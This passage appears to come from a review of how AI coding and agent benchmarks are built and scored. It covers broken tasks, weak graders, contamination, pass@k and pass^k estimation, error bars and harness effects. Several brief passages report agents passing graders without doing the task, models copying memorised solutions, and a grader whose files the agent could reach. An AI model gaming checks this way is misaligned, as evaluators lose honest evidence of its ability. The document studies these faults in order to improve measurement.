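In Terminal-Bench, agents must also deal with the consequences of their own earlier actions. A bad edit to a repository is easy to see and undo, but a changed setting or a program still running in the background is harder to notice and can cause trouble many steps later. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests agents that take over another agent's unfinished attempt, therefore recreated half-finished Terminal-Bench attempts by replaying all of the first agent's commands and saving the running programs along with the files.

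### Work that none of them tests

All three suites are designed to give the agent a clear request. The screening for Verified removed vague issues, Pro's designers added details until the tests were fair, and Terminal-Bench's reviewers check that instructions match the tests. Automatic grading requires this clarity, but an engineer often has to find out what a customer wants or notice that the request is a bad idea. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests agents on ambiguous requests from its users' real sessions, and the best score in its version 3.1 results was 72.9%. Cursor also enters its own models, so it isn't a neutral source for comparing developers.

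The agents also work without colleagues who might answer questions, object to a design or change the same file while they work. Deng and Da list code review and conflicting changes as subjects for future benchmarks. *SWE-Residual* covers one part of teamwork by having agents inherit a previous agent's work, but they get no handover notes and can't ask that agent what it was trying to do.

Finally, each attempt ends when it is graded and the next task starts from a fresh copy, so an agent never has to extend its own code in a later task. A patch that is confusing or hard to change gets the same mark as a good one if both pass the tests. Project maintainers care how clear and easy to change the code is, and they reject some patches that pass all the tests.

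## Broken tasks, weak graders and leaked answers

A benchmark's tests can reject a correct solution if they require something the task description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name. They can also accept a wrong solution if they leave part of the requested behaviour unchecked, as HumanEval's original tests did.

Suppose an agent really solves a share $q$ of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share $\beta$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. Then

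$$\text{measured score}=q(1-\beta)+(1-q)\,\alpha$$

Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests give the wrong result. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problems. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

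At those rates, an agent that solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solves 90% would score about 69%. The errors would cancel out only for an agent that solves 26%. Faulty tests therefore raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones, which here would shrink the gap between any two agents' scores by about a third.

Datacurve's figures for DeepSWE were much lower, at 1.1% and 0.3%. The company has an obvious interest in that comparison.

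### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex ran the tests and searched the repository, partly to see whether nearby code would resolve an apparent ambiguity. After several passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

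It found four main kinds of fault:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the description doesn't ask for.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

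Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The other faulty tasks, where a correct solution could fail, make up about 25% of the benchmark by the engineers' count, or 23% by the agents'. If nobody could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 75% to 77%.

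The best published score is 80.3%, so the top agent must have passed some of the tasks that reviewers thought were unfair (at least 26 by the reviewing agents' count, at least 36 by the engineers'). The reviewers may have been too harsh, or the agent may have guessed unstated function names from the project's naming conventions or remembered them from training. The score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

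OpenAI's 30% could also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Lenient tests were very common. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. Another task's tests were copied from a version of the project in which "is not one of" meant the same as "is one of", so an agent that implements "is not one of" correctly fails. A reader who had audited the whole set replied that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which implies a maximum score of 76% to 85%.

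### Two estimates for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's earlier audit, in February 2026, covered the 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

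One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails before the tests start. A wide test comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs in one function. The tests check all three, but only one is described in the task.

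Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. If the rate is the same among tasks that only one or two of the entries solved, the total rises to 10%.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the different denominators. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of 138 difficult tasks, which is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. This is still well above Brand and Denain's 10%, even though they counted doubtful cases as invalid. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, and so more chances to notice a fault. The two teams also chose their tasks differently, and Brand and Denain's sample of 40 is small.

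Both estimates start from tasks that models failed, so they largely miss tests that are too easy to pass. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automatically written graders, cites a study that found 26 tasks in Verified, or 5.2%, whose tests accepted wrong patches. If none of these were among OpenAI's 82, more than a fifth of the benchmark would have a known fault.

How surprising the highest scores are depends on which estimate is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If 5% to 10% of tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 90% to 95%, and 93.9% would be surprising only if the share of impossible tasks were toward the 10% end. If all 82 of OpenAI's flawed tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be under 84%, and the model would have passed at least 51 tasks that it shouldn't have been able to pass.

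OpenAI had already seen this on a smaller scale with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and a correct estimate that Django had added it around version 4.1. The model seems to have learned this from Django's release notes. Memory is particularly useful on a broken task because it can supply the detail that the description left out.

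### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Faults like these are common outside SWE-bench too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist based on 17 widely used benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an attempt if and only if the task was solved. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, and seven with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how results were reported, and eight lacked an acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

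The table gives the largest errors they measured.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Help customers change bookings | Doing nothing passes the requests that an agent should refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | The grader's files aren't isolated from the agent | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
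| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use a desktop computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Errands on replica websites | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |

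The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are errors in the scores of real agents, whereas the τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could score without solving the tasks. The score of an agent that tries to solve them might be off by much less. Still, the τ-bench result is embarrassing, because an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points less than an agent that did nothing.

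The WebArena figure also covers only some of the grader's errors. Lù and colleagues found that, in real runs, WebArena's rules rejected so many correct answers that they understated success by about a third.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of its checks counted evidence of an attempted attack as a success, which inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. They noticed another fault because agents kept passing the same check in trial runs, which was suspicious for a difficult task. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

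A benchmark's own developers can easily mistake such faults for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which agents rebuild old software. The researchers found 28 defects in their graders, 24 of which caused correct work to fail, and they had at first blamed the model for all but one. They suggest checking the answer key when several independently written solutions agree with each other but disagree with the key.

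### Evidence of contamination

SWE-bench's tasks come from popular public repositories, and most of the fixes are several years old. Training data that includes a recent copy of Django's code probably contains many of the corrected files, even if the model's developer removed the benchmark. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer what it contains.

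OpenAI did this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that its questions hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Gemini reproduced the fix's rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identifier. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word.

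OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks were affected. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the affected tasks in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their reviewers revealed each issue to a model gradually, without giving it the code, and noted when it supplied specific details it hadn't been told. Every model did this on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

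The 65% includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might work out. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% elsewhere. Much of this apparent recall could therefore be good guessing.

Evidence that a model remembers a task also doesn't show how much the memory raised its score. To measure that, Chen and colleagues consistently renamed the repositories' files, functions and classes, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the issue, while keeping the same bug. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash went from 72.8% to 66.8% and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue caused almost none. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the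 original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

This suggests that familiarity mainly helps agents find their way around the code. But the new names may also make the code harder to understand, which would lower scores even for a model that had never seen the project. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 solved tasks. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the check can't rule out some added difficulty.

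*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated which fixes were still present in the code when each model's training data ended, removed the corresponding tasks, and recalculated the leaderboard scores on the rest. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, the largest drop was from 70.4% to 62.1%, a relative drop of 11.8%. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, all ten scores dropped by at least 20%, although only 21 to 25 such tasks remained.

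The remaining tasks are harder overall, which accounts for part of the decline. For example, the top entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but the different mix of tasks would have lowered its score to about 76.3% even if its success rate within each difficulty group had stayed the same. More than half of its drop is therefore unrelated to memory. Wu and colleagues found that the overall relative drop shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. The newer models seem to depend less on having seen the fix, and the ranking still reflects real progress.

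Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to estimate the probability that Claude Mythos Preview had memorised each patch, based on evidence such as copied code and distinctive comments. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, the model kept its lead over earlier ones however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious cases. This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain the improvement, but such a filter could miss subtler help from memory, such as knowing which file to open or which function names the tests use.

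### New and private tasks

The obvious remedy is to use tasks that the model can't have seen. LiveCodeBench did this with programming contest problems, and SWE-rebench, the source of Chen and colleagues' 110 newer tasks, does it with repository tasks. DeepSWE has people write its 113 tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the tasks involve real open-source projects, but nobody submits the solutions to those projects, so the answers stay out of their public code. SWE-bench Pro keeps some of its tasks private. Even on its public tasks, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

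New tasks stop being new once developers train the next models. Private tasks last longer, but outsiders can't inspect them. Researchers found most of the faults described above because they could read the tasks and tests, and a private set could have just as many without anyone noticing.

A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove contamination either. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, but the newer tasks may be harder. Chen and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it uses the same task with and without the familiar names.

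### Lucky passes

An agent can also produce a passing patch by working in a way that nobody would want to rely on. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 successful attempts by eight models at 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands harness. Its software labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or organising, then compares the attempt with a map of other successful attempts at the same task. It lowers the score for going round in circles, repeating failed actions or skipping important stages.

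It classed 10.7% of the successes, or 122 attempts, as "lucky passes". In 42 of these, the agent kept trying similar changes until one worked. In 41, it seemed to have made only part of the fix, and the tests didn't catch the omission. Another 19 were short attempts with no checking, and five involved long, unfocused exploration. The last 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual route, so it is unfair to call them lucky.

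Only the 41 apparently incomplete fixes, 3.6% of the successes, are grading errors in the usual sense. That figure is tentative because the software identified these fixes from the pattern of actions. The other lucky passes may be good patches, but they still raise a concern about reliability, because an agent that succeeds by repeated guessing will do worse where tests are slow or mistakes are hard to undo.

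Lucky passes ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's successes to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, at 77.3%, but 18.7% of its successes were lucky. GPT-4o ranked last by pass rate but third by the quality of its successful attempts. The higher rank doesn't make it a better agent than the models it overtook, because it solved only 34.9% of its attempts.

### Passing without doing the task

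Agents have sometimes passed a grader's checks without doing the task at all. This needn't be deliberate, and these passes count toward the success rate like any others.

Evaluators deal with this in several ways. In the runs described in its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks internet access and removes records that could contain the human fix. Anthropic has screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, stopped using SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied existing solutions.

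These precautions also make published scores harder to compare. If one developer excludes suspicious tasks and another reports all 500, a lead of a point or two could come entirely from the exclusions.

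## Counting attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Even with sound tasks and a fair grader, one set of runs can produce very different scores depending on how attempts are counted. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time (pass@1). At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks (pass@5), and all five succeeded on 15.5% (pass^5).

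### Estimating pass@k

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they run the agent $n$ times and count the successes, $c$.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, estimate pass@k from these counts by considering every possible group of $k$ different attempts. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is

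$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all tasks. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if researchers repeated the experiment many times. Each group of $k$ independent attempts has probability $(1-p)^k$ of containing only failures, so the expected fraction of such groups is also $(1-p)^k$.

A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the original formula, giving $1-(1-c/n)^k$. With ten attempts, three successes and $k=5$, the two methods give

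$$1-\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{21}{252}=0.917\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.7^5=0.832$$

The shortcut is equivalent to picking five attempts when the same attempt can be picked more than once. A single failure can then count several times, so groups made up entirely of failures come up too often.

The shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average because the number of successes varies from one set of ten attempts to another. A task with $p$ exactly 0.3 has a pass@5 of 0.832, but the agent will sometimes succeed once in ten attempts and sometimes five times. The low counts pull the shortcut's result down by more than the high counts raise it. Averaged over all possible counts, the shortcut gives 0.760, about seven points too low, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.832. They found that some of the shortcut's bias remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. A developer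 who used the shortcut could therefore get a higher pass@k for the same model just by running more attempts.

The number of attempts, $n$, must be at least $k$, because four attempts, for example, don't contain any group of five. No other formula removes this limit, because the average value of any estimate based on $n$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. When $n<k$, that polynomial can't match $(1-p)^k$, which has degree $k$, for every $p$. Running many more than $k$ attempts makes the estimate less noisy, since with $n=k$ each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

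### τ-bench and pass^k

A high pass@k is little comfort to a shop whose agent refunds the wrong order on its first try. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work like this. For each task, its estimator gives the share of groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a task with three successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is $3/45$, or 0.067, and pass^5 is zero. The shortcut $(c/n)^k$ overestimates pass^2 here, giving 0.09.

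τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants the one that saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

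The customer's wording varies from run to run, so pass^k measures whether the agent can handle the same request in different conversations. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some requests almost every time and others inconsistently.

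Some of the agent's mistakes would be hard to correct. One customer wanted to exchange two items, but the policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent had to include both items in the same exchange. It exchanged only one, which left no way to exchange the other.

The grader can also miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. The agent's real consistency could therefore be lower than its pass^k.

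Researchers have since extended the benchmark. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, with 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too. *CAST* (2026) still uses pass^k, on both the original benchmark and τ-trait, a 218-task extension with more varied customers.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose model A always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each task. On average, both would score 50% on a leaderboard that reports pass@1.

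| Attempts (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Pass@k measures how often an agent finds at least one right answer in $k$ tries. This is useful when a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can pick out the right answer. Model B is much better for such work because its user can keep running it until an answer passes, which takes two attempts on average, whereas extra attempts with model A don't help.

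Pass^k measures how often an agent gets the same job right in all k attempts. It suits unattended work where any failure is serious, such as changing flight bookings. An operator who found out which half of the jobs model A reliably gets right could trust it with those, but couldn't trust model B with any of them.

Pass^k is easy to overinterpret, though. If eight different requests come in at random, models A and B each have a 0.4% chance of getting all eight right, because both have a 50% chance of success on each request. Model A has an advantage only if requests recur and the operator can recognise the ones it fails.

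Real agents fall between A and B. If the DeepSWE-preview agent had the same chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Its actual scores were 52.9% and 15.5%. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. It succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks and at least once on about 78%. That leaves 22% that it never solved and 42% where the result varied.

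### When pass@1 includes many attempts

As with Reflexion, a developer can report pass@1 for any system that submits one answer per task, however many it produced along the way.

In best-of-n selection, an agent makes $n$ attempts and a program or another model chooses one to submit. The result depends on how good the selector is. With five attempts by the DeepSWE-preview agent, picking at random would score 34.4% and a perfect selector would score 52.9%. On HumanEval, choosing Codex's most probable solution captured only about a sixth of the possible gain.

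Retries can have a similar effect. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries on OSWorld, telling them only that the previous attempt had failed. Under this rule, model B would score 98% and model A would still score 50%. The agents' success rates rose from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi 2.5, from 57.6% to 64.5% for the GPT-5 agent and from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers disclose the retries, but their table lists the new scores under the same single-attempt heading as the old ones, so anyone who copied only the numbers would mistake them for first-try results.

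An agent with access to the hidden tests can also get extra attempts within a single run by editing its code and rerunning the tests until they pass. Running visible tests doesn't count as extra attempts, because programmers do that too.

I think the fairest rule is to let an agent use whatever information it would have in real work. A coding agent may be able to run a test suite to decide whether to try again. A customer-service agent usually has nothing comparable and, as Yao and colleagues point out, gets only one chance to serve the customer.

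Best-of-n selection is still legitimate, and a company may be happy to pay for five attempts if the selected patch is better. But readers need to know how many attempts the system made, how it chose between them and what they cost. Otherwise, a higher score than that of a system that made one attempt could be due to a larger budget rather than a better model.

### Test cases and mixed agents

The pass@k formula works only if $n$ and $c$ count independent attempts at the same task. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show what happens if a program uses the number of unit tests instead. One submission passes four of its ten tests, and another passes two of its five. For $k=5$, the formula gives the first submission

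$$1-\frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=0.976$$

and the second one 1.000, because there are only three failed tests and so no group of five failures. Yet neither submission solved its task. Each is a single failed attempt, and a pass@5 score can't be estimated from one attempt at all.

Tests of the same code aren't independent either, since one mistake can cause several to fail, and a patch can pass nearly all of them without solving the task. In a small trial by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Code passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests on five SWE-bench Verified tasks but solved only one of the tasks.

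Jiang and colleagues describe the error as current practice, but they demonstrate it in CodeBench, their own framework. They report that it inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate comes from simulated agents, so it doesn't show that published leaderboards are wrong by a similar amount. Their corrected metric, "reliability@k", is confusingly named because it uses the pass@k formula. For $k$ above 1, it measures the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, not how reliably it succeeds.

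Another mistake is to combine attempts by different agents and credit the whole improvement to their different skills. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared a coding agent that used a command-line shell with one that used an interactive debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state. After a single run of each, the debugger agent appeared to solve problems that the shell agent couldn't.

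To test this, the researchers ran each agent three times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For a task that agent $m$ solves in $c_m$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ different agents succeeds, with one run each, is

$$\text{pass}_X\text{@}k=1-\prod_{m=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{c_m}{n}\right)$$

Multiplying observed rates is unbiased here because each factor comes from a different agent's runs. With GPT-OSS-120B as the model, one shell run solved 56.7% of the tasks, a shell run plus a debugger run solved 60.0%, and two shell runs solved 64.7%. Since a second shell run helped more than a debugger run, the gain from adding the debugger does not by itself show that the tools complement each other. Two shell runs also solved more than the mixed pair with Nemotron-3-Ultra, the other model in the study (62.7% versus 60.3%).

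Most of the debugger's apparent specialisation was therefore luck. The experiment covered only two models and one debugger, and it included few tasks that needed large fixes, where a debugger might help more. Still, any claim that a second agent adds new abilities needs a comparison with a second run of the original agent.

### Chance differences between scores

A benchmark score is also an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent makes one attempt at each of $N$ tasks and succeeds on a share $s$, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

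$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\pm1.96\times\text{SE}$$

The table gives the width of the interval on each side of the score, in percentage points.

| Score | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±4.4 |
| 80% | ±7.8 | ±3.5 |
| 90% | ±5.9 | ±2.6 |

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 54.0% and Claude Opus 4 at 44.0% on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The models are only five tasks apart, and the interval around the higher score extends almost 14 points on each side. In the same table, o4-mini scores 22.0% at low reasoning effort and 18.0% at high effort, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show that more reasoning hurt.

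These intervals combine two kinds of chance: which tasks are in the benchmark, and whether the agent happens to succeed on a particular run. If the agent makes $K$ attempts at each task, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score becomes

$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the agent's chance of success on a task and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts at that task. More attempts reduce only the second term. For models A and B, the interval is ±9.8 points on 100 tasks with one attempt each. With ten attempts per task, model B's interval shrinks to ±3.1, but model A's stays the same, because repeating a task that it always solves adds no information.

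For the same reason, five attempts at each of 100 tasks don't count as 500 tasks. Counting them that way would give model A an interval of ±4.4 points instead of the correct ±9.8. Tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. Because SWE-bench Verified relies heavily on Django, the interval for Python bug-fixing in general is probably wider than the simple formula gives. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

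To measure how much scores vary between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but a developer who published only its best run could have reported 26.4%.

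They calculate that detecting a real two-point improvement would typically take about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement would take 36. These figures assume the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They account only for variation between runs on these 500 tasks, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the better agent would also score higher on other tasks.

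Comparing models task by task reduces uncertainty with less compute than adding runs. If two agents score near 50% on 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has an interval of about ±6.2 points when an analyst treats the scores as unrelated. But many of the same tasks are usually hard for both agents. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, using the difference on each task narrows the interval to ±4.4 points. Outsiders can do this only if developers publish the result for each task, not just the total.

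Scores on a single task often vary more between runs than the averages suggest. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model earned 0.80 of the available credit on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini earned 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on the third. The best Qwen run matched the best Claude Opus run, but Qwen didn't reach that score consistently.

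### Consistency in current models

Strong models make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers built them from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

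The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeats and related questions, these models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the corresponding measure that requires only one success.

Independent errors could explain a drop of this size. An agent with a 96% to 98% chance on each of four independent questions would get all four right 85% to 92% of the time. The result suggests that the errors are spread across many families, since the consistency score would have dropped much less if the models had always failed the same few. Scattered errors are harder for users to plan around. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

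Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that tools and harnesses wouldn't affect the results, which makes their exam evidence about the models. An agent's runs have more opportunities to diverge. In one of the SWE-bench runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in two attempts at a Django task, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt went straight to one file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the problem.

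Both attempts used temperature zero, but small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a word of the output. Temperature zero can also make an agent perform worse. In one harness, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

An agent can reach the same outcome on every run but take different actions to get there. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore also measures whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. Pass^k doesn't measure either, although unpredictable actions make an agent harder to audit and unpredictable costs make it harder to budget for.

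Some inconsistency between attempts comes from instructions that don't state everything the grader requires. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's tasks to make these requirements explicit, without adding details that would make the tasks trivial. The GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, the same as its pass@1 with the original instructions. The rewritten tasks included information from the grading scripts that a real user might not think to provide, so an agent in ordinary use would have to ask for it.

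## How the harness changes the score

Changing the harness can move the same model's score by 30 points, while rerunning the same agent usually moves it by a few.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
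| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% (standard) | 100% (adapted to OpenAI's models) | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 83.4% (OpenCode) | 86.8% (Claude Code) | 3.4 |

The first pair of scores comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where Zhang and colleagues compare SEAL, SWE-bench Pro's standard harness, with Anthropic's coding product. The second comes from *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) that covers 50 of Verified's 500 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 70.3% for the standard harness is ARC Prize's figure, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The last pair comes from Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*.

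Two harnesses usually differ in many ways at once, so gaps like these don't identify the setting responsible.

### What the harness keeps in the prompt

A model has no memory between requests, so its only information about the run is what the harness puts in the prompt. The simplest harness includes every previous action and observation, but a long record takes more compute to process, can exceed the model's input limit, and may make an important error message easy to miss. Many harnesses therefore summarise older steps or search them for relevant passages, at the risk of leaving out something the model needs later.

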